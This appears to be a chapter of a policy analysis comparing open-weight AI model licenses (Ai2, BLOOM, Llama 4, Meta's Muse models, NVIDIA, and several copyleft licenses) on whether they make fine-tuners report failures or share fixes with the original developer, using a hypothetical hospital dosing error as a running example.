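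The low-risk license covered Ai2's *tulu-2-dpo-70b*, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. Anyone who trained the model further and released the result had to send Ai2 a report, but the license had no provision for passing that report on to Meta, the base model's developer.

Ai2 had planned to use the licenses first for the OLMo project, which included the Dolma dataset. But in February 2024, less than a month after version 2.0 took effect, Ai2 released OLMo's weights, code and intermediate checkpoints under Apache 2.0. The newsletter Interconnects noted at the time that Dolma remained under the ImpACT license. Ai2 does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose different terms for the model. That August, Ai2 also put an Apache 2.0 label on *llama-3.1-tulu-2-dpo-70b* (2024), a version of Tulu 2 based on Llama 3.1.

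Nobody seems to have published a count of the impact reports that Ai2 received, and no completed report seems to be publicly available. Ai2 said it planned to show reports on its website "in the future". Under the low-risk license, people could have reported privately without Ai2 publishing anything. The absence of public reports is more informative for Dolma, because version 1.0 of the medium-risk license required the makers of derivatives to publish their own reports. Perhaps few people released derivatives, few complied, or the reports are in places that are hard to search.

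Some people did pass on the license's name. For example, chujiezheng's *Update README.md* proposed adding the low-risk license to the page of a model based on Llama 2. The proposed change was three lines of text, but labeling a model doesn't report it to Ai2.

### Why Dolma moved to another license

Dolma's license drew criticism soon after the dataset's release. The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs* reported that some critics thought the license had too many clauses to count as open source. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the user hac541309 asked whether Ai2 could release Dolma's copyleft-licensed Wikipedia articles and public-domain books under ImpACT terms. If it could not, it would also have had weaker grounds for demanding reports from people who used that text.

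On April 15, 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a database license that allows copying and modification as long as people credit the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used the dataset in unexpected ways, such as trying to predict which data the makers of closed models had trained on, training multilingual models, and testing cheaper training methods. Their feedback persuaded Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible license. People who already had Dolma could use their copies under the new terms, so they too no longer had to report future derivatives.

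The change also made it easier to describe Ai2's work as open source. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant thought OLMo now probably met the Initiative's proposed definition of open source AI.

Ai2's explanation doesn't mention impact reports, and other burdens in the old license could have led to the decision. Users couldn't share unmodified copies of Dolma, and they had to include the list of forbidden uses in their own licenses. They may have objected to these terms more than to the reporting form.

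Ai2 had designed the reports to collect information like the unexpected uses it listed. It didn't say how it learned of those uses, but researchers who publish papers about a dataset disclose how they used it without being required to. Hospital firms that privately correct a dosing error don't usually publish the fix.

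## The BLOOM, Llama and NVIDIA licenses: safety terms for people who modify models

Ai2's licenses were unusual in requiring fine-tuners to report anything. The licenses for BigScience's BLOOM, Meta's Llama 4 and NVIDIA's open models are better known, and they also contain safety terms for people who modify the models. Most of these terms limit what fine-tuners may do or set out what they owe their own users. None of these licenses requires a fine-tuner to tell the original developer about a failure or a fix.

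| License | Term | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Bind your own users to the use restrictions | Downstream |
| BLOOM | Make reasonable efforts to use the latest version | Downstream, because it brings the developer's fixes to users |
| Llama 4 | Pass on the license and Meta's copyright notice | Downstream |
| Llama 4 | Display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" | Toward the public |
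| Llama 4 | Tell end users about known dangers | Downstream |
| Llama 4 | Report violations, bugs and related problems | Upstream, but worded as a request |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Do not weaken the model's guardrails | Neither, because nobody has to send anything |
| NVIDIA, 2025 and 2026 | Let NVIDIA use any feedback | Upstream, if the fine-tuner chooses to send some |

### BLOOM and the duty to stay up to date

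BigScience, an open research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a responsible AI license (RAIL), which allows free reuse except for a list of forbidden uses. The resources used to develop BLOOM had an Apache 2.0 license, but BigScience (2022) changed the terms for the model to promote "not just open-access to its artifacts, but also a responsible use".

People then kept asking whether BLOOM was open and whether they could share modified versions. They could, but BigScience realized that the name "RAIL" did not make this clear. That August it published OpenRAIL-M, a similar license for any AI model. The aim stated in the license's preamble is "both the open and responsible downstream use" of the model (BigScience, 2022). Neither license's stated purpose included learning from downstream users.

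Other developers who chose such licenses gave similar reasons. For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues interviewed four people who had released AI models or software under these licenses. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said that existing open-source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission".

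Under the BLOOM license, anyone who passes the model on must require their users to comply with the paragraph that contains the restrictions. That requirement is in the same paragraph, so those users must bind their own users too. If the hospital firm built its product on BLOOM and sold it to twenty hospitals, the restrictions would apply to each hospital and to any clinic that got a copy from one. Ai2's reporting duty, by contrast, may end with the first fine-tuner. A drafter who wanted every later fine-tuner to report failures could put the duty in a paragraph that, like BLOOM's, must be passed on with the model.

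The license also covers fixes, but only those from the original developer, BigScience. It requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." If BigScience corrected BLOOM's warfarin advice and released a new version, a hospital running the old one would have to try to upgrade. The GPL has no such rule, so the owner of a router can keep running an outdated kernel.

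The license leaves unclear how much a fine-tuner must do to meet this duty. The restrictions cover "the Model or a Derivative of the Model", while the duty to update mentions only the model, so a firm running its own fine-tuned version could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. Even if it does, "reasonable efforts" might not include repeating months of fine-tuning, testing and hospital approval for a small improvement. BigScience also has no list of the people who hold copies, so it can't tell them about a new version.

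In the same paragraph, BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely and to update the model electronically. BigScience can't reach a copy on a hospital's own servers, so these rights have little effect there.

The duty to update could still encourage people to send failure reports. A firm that never replaces its base model gains nothing from a correction. If the duty leads the firm to adopt three later versions, the expected saving from the failure report in the earlier example rises from zero to 1.2 days, slightly more than the one day needed to prepare the report.

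### Llama 4: ownership, names and notices

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), fine-tuners own their modifications. If the hospital firm corrected Llama's warfarin advice, it would own the correction, and the license would give Meta no right to use it. Ai2's high-risk license would have given the correction to Ai2.

A firm that distributes its version of Llama must include a copy of the license and Meta's copyright notice. It must also start the model's name with "Llama" and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, in the product's interface or in its documentation. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a mention in the first few sentences of a product's "about" page is prominent enough, but a footnote in a four-page article is not.

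These labels could help Meta find modified models. It could search Hugging Face for names that begin with "Llama", test those models and write to their makers. But the labels don't describe what anyone changed. A company that uses Llama to write training text for a separate model must also put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. A search by name would therefore mix modified versions of Llama, which probably share any error in its weights, with separate models that may not.

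Companies have to contact Meta only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, in which case they must ask for a separate license. This is a commercial term, and a company could satisfy it without mentioning safety.

For everything else, Meta depends on what people choose to reveal. It says in the FAQ that it can't see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them.

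The license also requires licensees to follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which mainly lists forbidden uses. One item forbids people to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. If the hospital firm knew about the warfarin error and shipped the model anyway, it would have to warn the product's users. This is the closest the Llama terms come to requiring failure reports, but the warning goes to users rather than Meta. Adding "and Meta" after "end users" would turn it into a reporting clause, but like any duty to report known failures, it would discourage testing.

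### Is "Please report" a duty?

The policy ends with a passage that does point upstream. It begins "Please report any violation of this Policy" and extends to software bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation. Meta lists four channels:

- a page on the code-hosting site GitHub, for issues with the model;
- a feedback form, for risky content that the model generates;
- a page for bugs and security concerns;
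- an email address, for violations of the policy and unlicensed uses.

The warfarin error could go to the GitHub page, as an issue with the model, or to the feedback form, as risky content. GitHub issues are public, which is acceptable for a dosing error but not for a failure that an attacker could exploit.

The passage can arguably be read as an obligation. The license incorporates the policy by reference, which makes the policy part of the agreement. A licensee's use of the model must "adhere to" the policy, and Meta can end the license if the licensee breaches any term. The policy also contains more than advice, since it withholds the license for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union.

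But incorporating a request into a contract doesn't make it a promise. Meta introduces the forbidden uses with "You agree you will not" and the reporting channels with "Please". The reporting passage sets no deadline and doesn't specify what a report must contain. The duty to follow the policy covers how people use the model, and keeping quiet about an error is not a forbidden use. Meta also knew how to require reporting, because its list of forbidden conduct includes "failure to report Child Sexual Abuse Material". If a court found the wording ambiguous, it might well resolve the doubt against Meta, which wrote it.

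The policy's history supports the same reading. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same request and lists the same four channels. By Llama 4, Meta had added a ban on intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, but it hadn't made reporting compulsory. The hospital firm could therefore ignore the request without breaking the license.

### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta has since released open-weight models under two quite different sets of terms. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, came out under Apache 2.0 on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). People who fine-tune it don't have to put "Llama" or "Muse" in their model's name or follow a use policy. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

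The much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on October 15 under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) explains the terms. Developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software for free, but a company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

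The hosting rule is the only one of these terms that requires a company to contact Meta, and it applies based on the company's revenue. In its announcement, Meta also invites people who have built or published something with the model to share it on Hugging Face's forums, saying "we'd love to see what you create". A firm is more likely to respond by sharing a successful product than by listing dosing errors.

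Meta does not release the weights of all its models. It is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

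### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops open-weight models, took a stricter approach to safety than Meta and then abandoned it within a year. NVIDIA's license of April 28, 2025 automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail contained in the model (NVIDIA, 2025). A guardrail is a measure that keeps a model from behaving harmfully, such as a filter or a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. The version of October 24, 2025 made an exception for people who put in "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025). The Open Model Agreement of April 2, 2026 has no guardrail clause (NVIDIA, 2026).

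| | April 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening a guardrail | Ends the license | Ends the license unless a similar guardrail replaces it | No term |
| NVIDIA's ethics terms | Apply | Apply | No term |
| Changes to the license | NVIDIA may make them for legal or regulatory reasons, and users must accept them or stop | Same | No term |
| Suing anyone over the model for patent or copyright infringement | Ends the license | Same | Same |
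| Feedback | NVIDIA may use it freely | Same | Same |

The October exception mattered to specialized users. Suppose an NVIDIA model refuses to discuss dangerous doses of any drug. Hospital pharmacists have to discuss them to catch mistakes, so a firm serving hospitals trains the model to answer. Under the April text, the firm would have lost its license for weakening a guardrail. Under the October text, it could keep the license by restricting those answers to ward staff who have logged in, if that restriction counts as a "substantially similar" guardrail. The license includes no criteria for judging this.

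A firm could also have broken the April rule by accident, because the clause didn't mention intent. Training on ordinary medical questions can weaken a model's refusals, as happened to the Llama model in the *RefusalGuard* experiment. The license defines the model to include its learned weights, so a firm couldn't rely on the argument that a "guardrail contained in the Model" means a separate mechanism, such as a filter, and not a pattern in the weights. The October exception wouldn't have helped either, because a firm that doesn't know it has weakened a guardrail has no reason to install a replacement.

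This gave firms a reason not to report failures. A firm that told NVIDIA "your model complies with more harmful requests after we fine-tune it" would be admitting to conduct that had already ended its license, even though NVIDIA would want that information. A developer that wanted both guardrails and reports could promise not to terminate the license of a firm that promptly reported accidental safety damage and repaired it. NVIDIA instead removed the clause, which made reporting less risky but also removed the main contractual reason to preserve the guardrails.

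### Which NVIDIA models changed license, and why

The clearest changes concern Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models. NVIDIA released the first Nemotron 3 model, Nano, in December 2025 under its Open Model License, according to Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025). NVIDIA's *LLM Info* now lists Nano and the larger Nemotron 3 Super under a different license, the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License. The forum user JockY compared the two licenses and pointed out that the new one has no guardrail clause and ends only if a licensee sues over patents or copyright.

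On May 28, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would switch to OpenMDW-1.1, the foundation's permissive license for AI models, for future releases in the Nemotron, Cosmos, Isaac GR00T and Ising families. The last three cover areas such as robotics, simulation and quantum computing. Nemotron 3 Ultra came out under OpenMDW-1.1 a week later, on June 4 (NVIDIA, 2026), and all the Nemotron 3.5 models use it too. NVIDIA did not move Nano and Super to OpenMDW. It also still uses the Open Model Agreement for some purposes, including for the copy of Meta's Muse Glimmer that it hosts.

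NVIDIA doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it dropped the guardrail clause. Users had complained about the old terms. *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a summary of a forum discussion about Super, describes "rug-pull" clauses that had made the model unattractive for many uses. A rug pull here is a change that takes away permission after people have built something that depends on it. The summary presents the new license as a sign that NVIDIA recognizes that restrictive terms reduce adoption.

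That is a reasonable guess, but the summary isn't entirely reliable. According to the summary, NVIDIA removed the attribution requirements, but JockY warns users to replace the old license notice with a new one. The complaints also covered several terms, so users may have cared most about NVIDIA's power to change the license, and NVIDIA may have dropped the guardrail clause as part of a general simplification. Even without complaints, NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep its terms simple, because people who run its models often buy its chips to do so.

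### The feedback clause

All three NVIDIA texts contain the same sentence about feedback, in which users agree that NVIDIA "may use it without restriction or compensation to You". This lets NVIDIA use any feedback it receives but doesn't require users to send any, so the hospital firm would comply fully even if it never told NVIDIA about the warfarin error.

Companies include such clauses to prevent disputes, such as a user demanding payment when an improvement they suggested appears in a product. The clause matters more for a fix than for a failure report, because the developer needs permission to use a fix. If the firm attached its several hundred corrected answers to the email, NVIDIA could argue that they were feedback and train its next model on them.

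The licenses don't define "feedback", so it is unclear whether an adapter would count too. Under the 2025 texts, fine-tuners own their modified models, but a firm can own an adapter and still have given NVIDIA permission to use it. The feedback clause also contains no promise of confidentiality. A careful firm would therefore send the description of the error and keep the answers, or ask for a separate agreement before sending them.

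The clause is much milder than a grant-back, because it covers only what the firm decides to send. It discourages sharing more than it discourages research, because a firm that sends answers through the normal channel for NVIDIA to test also allows NVIDIA to train on them.

Meta lists four places to send a report, but its Llama 4 license has no feedback clause. NVIDIA's licenses give it advance permission to use feedback but don't list anywhere to send a report. A developer could easily combine a reporting contact with a feedback clause, promise to keep reports confidential, and let the sender choose whether the developer may train on any attached data. This would make reports easier to send and to use, though fine-tuners would still decide whether to send them.

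### Does competition drive out demanding terms?

A developer considering whether to make reporting compulsory has to expect some fine-tuners to choose another model. If two models are equally good, a firm has little reason to choose the one with obligations. If this argument is right, competition among open-weight developers will eventually eliminate reporting clauses and leave only permissive licenses.

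NVIDIA's changes and the release of Muse Glimmer both fit the argument. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Glimmer's release under Apache 2.0 as part of an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. It quotes Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology group OpenUK, stressing that Glimmer has none of Llama's commercial restrictions. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open-source AI so that it could compete with Chinese rivals. Ai2 also moved OLMo to Apache 2.0, though it didn't attribute the change to competition.

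Muse Spark Open is the main counterexample. Meta released it two months after Glimmer, in the same market, but gave it a more restrictive license. It was not clearly the best open-weight model. Riley reports that in Meta's own comparison it scored 76.4 on a coding test, behind GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, which scored 85. But it beat every listed rival on a test of tool use, and on a test of agent work it scored 61.8 against 31.1 for Inkling, another American model. A company that wanted an American model for agent work had no close substitute, so Meta could set stricter terms than it could for a small model. Meta may also have had more revenue to protect.

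The terms that Meta kept place very little burden on most fine-tuners. The revenue threshold applies to companies that sell hosted access to the model, and a hospital firm that builds the model into its own software would never reach it. The firm also has no military customers to lose, and displaying the required label would take a few minutes. A duty to report dangerous failures would fall on ordinary fine-tuners and require real work, so competition would put more pressure on it than on the terms Meta kept. However, a firm that never found a dangerous failure would have nothing to report, and a developer could reduce the burden further by limiting the duty to severe failures.

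Restrictive terms can also spread despite competition when a popular model carries them. McDuff and colleagues found that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face with a RAIL rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL, and they link this to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, adopting such a license. Most people can comply with the use restrictions without any effort, so this growth is weaker evidence about duties that take effort. RAILs also ranked behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses by number of downloads.

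A fine-tuner's choice depends on how much better the restricted model is. Suppose a model with a reporting clause would save the hospital firm ten days of fine-tuning compared with the best permissive alternative, and the reports would take three days. The firm would accept the clause. If a new permissive model cut the saving to two days, the firm would choose that model for its next product. A developer could therefore require reports while it had a clear lead, but as its rivals caught up, it would have to make the reports less work or offer something in return.

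NVIDIA's experience is weak evidence of where that limit lies. Under its guardrail clause, a firm could lose the right to sell its whole product, perhaps because of an accident in training, and firms would plausibly pay much more to avoid that risk than to avoid three days of paperwork. Ai2's reporting duty came with other, heavier restrictions, so neither case isolates the effect of a reporting duty.

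Developers could weaken the pressure by acting together. One of McDuff and colleagues' interviewees said that writing a license was "not our expertise", and others wanted tick-box templates. The paper proposes standard licenses with optional clauses. If such a template offered a short, well-tested reporting clause, several developers could adopt it, and a fine-tuner would gain less by switching between them. The fine-tuner could still switch to a developer that had not adopted the clause.

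## Share-alike licenses applied to models

Instead of a reporting duty, a developer could require anyone who distributes a modified model to share it on the same terms, as the kernel's license does for code. Several people have written or proposed share-alike licenses for models. Each license has to specify what a fine-tuner must share, and whether a company must share a modified model that it only runs on its own servers. None seems to require a fine-tuner to report anything to the original developer.

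### What counts as a model's source

If the hospital firm's base model were licensed under version 3 of the GPL and the firm shipped its corrected version to twenty hospitals, it would owe each hospital the source. The GPL defines source as the preferred form for making modifications, which for a program is the text that programmers write. People disagree about what that form is for a model, and what the firm must share of its warfarin fix depends on the answer.

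One view is that the weights are the source, because fine-tuners change a model by training its weights further. The firm also started with only the weights. The hospitals would then have the source as soon as they had the model, and the firm could keep its pharmacists' corrected answers to itself. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this view. It presents a tool that checks AI projects for license conflicts and groups weights with source code rather than with compiled programs.

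On the opposing view, weights are a binary, because they determine what the model does but nobody can read them. The source is whatever produced them, including training code and data. inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a draft revised in June 2026, would let the owners of copyleft software declare that they read their license this way. Anyone who then distributed that software with a model inside would have to supply the weights, the model's design, the training code and settings, and instructions for retraining. For the data, the draft seems to accept a description detailed enough for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent dataset. The hospital firm might therefore describe its corrected answers without handing them over.

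*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 guide, goes further and suggests that a strong copyleft license such as the GPL would arguably cover the model, the training code and any new data. The original developer could then eventually get the answers, which are the most useful form of the fix. But the firm also trained on clinical notes, which it probably has no right to publish, so it might be unable to comply.

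A third position is that the GPL is the wrong kind of license for model weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) classifies weights as data and recommends an open data license for them. The Open Source Initiative combined several of these ideas in its 2024 definition of open source AI, which requires weights, code and detailed information about the training data. That definition determines which systems count as open source AI, but doesn't change a GPL licensee's obligations. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on whether ordinary open-source terms can govern weights.

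### How someone could close off a GPL model

Duan and colleagues go further, claiming that a licensee can turn a GPL-licensed model into a closed one without violating any terms. They argue that the GPL's duties begin with distribution, while companies usually offer access to models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions and receive answers.

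They demonstrated this with their tool, which contains the rules of more than forty licenses. In one test, a company combined two language models, one under the GPL and one under the AGPL, a stricter related license that also covers some online services. The company then sold either access to the combined model or text the model generated. The tool reported that the company had to disclose source if it sold access, but not if it sold the text. In a second test, the company sold access to an unmodified copy of the AGPL model, and the tool reported no duty to disclose source.

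The text a model generates matters because a competitor can train a new model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The new model may behave much like the old one without containing any of its weights.

Duan and colleagues set the tool to interpret licenses broadly and flag as many problems as possible, so the missing warnings are stronger evidence. Still, the tool applies its makers' reading of each license, and they also drafted the competing licenses that scored best in their comparison. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, points out that no court has tested their reading and that others are possible. Their reading also helps the hospital firm less than the claim suggests, because if the GPL covers weights at all, a firm that ships a modified model to hospitals has distributed it and can't release it under a closed license.

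The tool can raise 22 kinds of notice, warning and error. Only one concerns a report to a model's developer, and it refers to Ai2's Derivative Impact Report.

### Models offered only through an interface

A router's owner always has a copy of the kernel, because the router can't run without one, but a model's users rarely need a copy of the model. If the hospital firm kept its corrected model on its own servers and let ward staff use it through a web page, the GPL would give the hospitals no right to the weights.

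In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Yuskeselieva, an outside developer found the connection within hours in the responses from Cursor's interface. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership, and its modified MIT license had no share-alike clause. But even the GPL would not have entitled Cursor's users to the modified weights, because they received only the model's answers.

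The Free Software Foundation wrote the AGPL to address the same gap in ordinary software. According to CytoCV, a software project that uses the license, anyone who lets people use a modified version over a network must prominently offer those users its source. Under this rule, a nurse using the firm's web page could request the source of the corrected model. The original developer could do the same if it opened an account, a route to the fix that the GPL doesn't provide. But the developer would first have to know that the product existed and had something worth requesting.

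The AGPL doesn't settle what counts as a model's source, though. The firm could provide a file of weights, and the nurse could object that the source includes the training data.

### The Fair AI Public License

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* defines a model as weights, parameters and other products of training, including intermediate checkpoints. It counts any model based on the licensed one as a "derived model" and any training or merging as a way to "modify" a model. Its definition of source code includes models but "does not include any datasets used to train a model."

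The hospital firm must give the source and the license to anyone it gives a copy. If the firm modifies the model and offers it over a network, it must give users a reasonable way to get the source, such as a download link. When users can reach only the derived model, the firm may offer that model alone.

The hospitals would therefore get the corrected weights but not the corrected answers. The duty probably doesn't cover the firm's filter either, unless the filter counts as part of the modified software. To use the fix, the original developer would have to find someone with a copy, then separate the warfarin correction from the firm's other changes. The developer would at least have permission to use the weights, because the firm must release them under the same license or one that allows as much.

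The network term may apply to a hospital that fine-tunes the model for its own wards. The license covers "users" without excluding employees, so ward staff could arguably request the weights. A nurse who obtained the weights could publish them but would not be required to.

The license also states that its rules are both promises and conditions, so a developer could try to enforce them as a contract or through copyright. Anyone who breaks the sharing rules keeps the license if they take all practical steps to comply within 30 days of a written complaint. Licensees may also choose the AGPL instead of this license, so a firm that found the definition of source inconvenient could switch, although the AGPL might require it to share more.

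### ModelGo's share-alike license

ModelGo is a family of model licenses from the National University of Singapore, where Moming Duan worked on them with colleagues and a law firm. Like Creative Commons licenses, they combine standard options such as attribution, non-commercial use and share-alike. The *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License Version 2.0* (2025) closes the hosting gap more completely than the AGPL does, because it counts offering a model through a website or an API as distribution. A company therefore has to share even an unmodified copy that it hosts.

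The table compares when each license would require somebody to share the source.

| Situation | GPL 3.0 | AGPL 3.0 | Fair AI | ModelGo share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm ships its modified model to hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm hosts its modified model for hospitals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm hosts an unmodified copy for hospitals | No | No | No | Yes |
| A hospital runs its own modified model for its staff | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

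The last entry is "probably not" because ModelGo's definition requires making the model available to a third party, and a hospital's own staff probably don't count as third parties.

The website for NUS's *ModelGo License* describes share-alike as keeping distributed versions open source "to the public", but the license text requires a copy only for the recipient. The hospital firm could comply by giving each hospital the modified model in the required form, and no one would have to put that model online or contact the original developer.

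It is less certain what counts as source. The May 2025 text excludes training datasets from the licensed materials, but it defines source as the preferred form for modifying and "reproducing" the work. Nobody can reproduce the firm's fine-tuned model without its training data, so a hospital could argue that the corrected answers were part of the source. A later draft dropped the word "reproducing", which weakens that argument.

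Duan (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License, Version 2.0*, submitted the license to the Open Source Initiative in June 2025, when no project was using it. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, had already doubted in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (2025) that copyleft was workable for models, because people might be unable to tell when it applied. ModelGo's side had argued that only a few commercial users would be worth suing. Chestek answered that this would invite opportunistic lawsuits, while careful individuals would avoid the model because they couldn't be sure of complying.

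The definition of source also caused trouble. Piana (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*, objected to calling a model's preferred form "source code" when it included much more than code. Duan changed the term to "Preferred Adaptable Form" two days later, but noticed that a company might claim API access was adaptable enough, since users can adapt a model's answers by changing their prompts. Under that reading, the company could comply with a share-alike license without releasing the weights.

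Duan withdrew the share-alike license in December 2025. One of the reasons Duan gave was that nearly all of the most popular models on Hugging Face have only a single upload, while downstream users make customized versions "without contributing back (and there is little reason to do so...)". A customized version is less general than the base model, so its maker gains little by offering it upstream. This is one person's observation, not a measurement, and a developer might correct its model in a new release instead of updating the old page. But Duan had spent months trying to get a copyleft model license approved, and the observation agrees with the earlier calculation that the hospital firm would save almost nothing by sending its fix.

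Distillation was another reason. Duan (2025) explained in *Output derivatives clause* that there was no reliable way to verify whether someone had trained a model on another model's output. Josh Berkus, an Open Source Initiative board member, had asked in the same discussion whether copyright could support such a clause. A revised draft that Duan posted in April 2026 treats distilled models as a separate category and requires them to carry the same license. Duan acknowledged that the draft doesn't fit the Open Source Definition.

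### Copyleft that starts with the training data

The licenses above apply to a released model and its modified versions. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a license that starts earlier, with the code used as training data. Under this Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) license, programmers who publish code would allow people to train on it only if the resulting model also came under copyleft terms. The proposal responds to companies that train on open-source code and release little in return.

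If the hospital firm's base model had trained on such code, the duty would first fall on the base model's developer. Copyleft usually continues through later versions, so if the firm distributed its fine-tuned model, that model would presumably have to be open too. The weights containing the warfarin correction would then be available, along with any training materials the license required. The programmers who wrote the code would have a claim to openness, but the license isn't designed to ensure that they or the model's developer learn about a fault.

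CCAI could even discourage the original developer from using a fix. Suppose the firm published its corrected answers under similar terms. The original developer could read them, but if it trained its next model on them, it might have to put that model under copyleft. A developer that sells a closed version of its model would probably write its own answers instead.

*Share Alike and ML*, a study of EU copyright law, identifies three legal difficulties in applying share-alike licenses to models: tracing which works went into a model, deciding whether the model is an adaptation of them, and dealing with exceptions that permit text and data mining. If such an exception lets a developer train on published code, the developer doesn't need the license and can ignore its conditions. inno3 adds that extending copyleft from code to a whole model might break the Open Source Definition's rule against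 restricting other works.

Shanklin and colleagues consider the license feasible under current copyright law, but they would not rely on it for safety. They want regulation alongside it, because a license that opens more models also makes more of them available for misuse.

### Paying to keep a modification private

Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models for recognizing objects in images, already applies the AGPL to trained models. It also sells an enterprise license as an alternative, which *License YOLO* tells customers to buy if they want to use a fine-tuned model in a closed product.

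A reply in *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, a thread on the company's forum, tells a user that the free option requires making the application code, training scripts and trained weights public, and that giving the source only to the customer is not enough. This is more than the AGPL requires, which is to offer the source to people who receive or use the software. A cautious company may well pay for a commercial license to avoid a dispute.

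This arrangement gives the companies with the most valuable improvements a reason to pay to keep them secret. If the hospital firm had a similar choice, it could pay the original developer and keep both the error and the fix secret.

Ultralytics also uses a separate contributor agreement, rather than relying on the AGPL, to obtain rights in other people's improvements. People who submit work grant it a permanent patent license, among other terms. A developer that sells closed licenses would need something like this to include an outsider's fix in the paid version, because a share-alike license would normally let it use the fix only on share-alike terms.

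### Copyleft against use restrictions

A developer worried about safety might want both share-alike and a list of forbidden uses. The GPL doesn't allow this combination, because it prohibits people who pass on the software from adding further restrictions, so that each recipient has the same freedom as the last. Chae and colleagues point out that an acceptable use policy on a copyleft model conflicts with the license, and that the license often takes precedence.

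If the firm merges a GPL model with one under BLOOM's license, it can use the merged model privately but can't distribute it without breaking one of the licenses. BLOOM's license requires the firm to pass on the use restrictions, and the GPL forbids it to impose them.

The Freedom of Development Project faced the same conflict with Stable Diffusion, whose license has use restrictions. The project wrote a separate version of its own license, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, which adds prohibited uses, and it warns that this version "is not a free software license". The ModelGo presets that Duan and colleagues list include share-alike licenses and responsible-use licenses, but none that combines the two.

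A reporting clause would meet the same obstacle, because it is also a further restriction. The hospital firm couldn't add "report dangerous failures to us" to the terms of a GPL model and pass it on. The model's original owner, though, can choose any terms for its own work. Even a contradictory license may hold up in court. The database company Neo4j had added a restriction on commercial sale to the AGPL, which contains a term letting recipients remove added restrictions. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that defends copyleft, a court nevertheless held that a recipient could not remove Neo4j's addition. A developer would still do better to write its reporting duty into a new license than to attach it to the GPL and rely on a court to resolve the contradiction.

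### A viral license for AI safety

Vendrov and Kozak proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that copyleft could spread safety practices in place of software freedom. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research is cumulative, and most projects build on existing code, libraries or trained models.
2. Almost all of these come under permissive licenses, which attach no safety conditions.
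3. The GPL shows that a license can make a property follow a work through any number of copies.
4. That property could be "safe", or at least "audited by an AI safety org".
5. Developers would accept the conditions rather than give up the licensed work.

If so, people bound by those practices would be more likely to build the first artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. The argument depends on the fifth premise, which is implicit.

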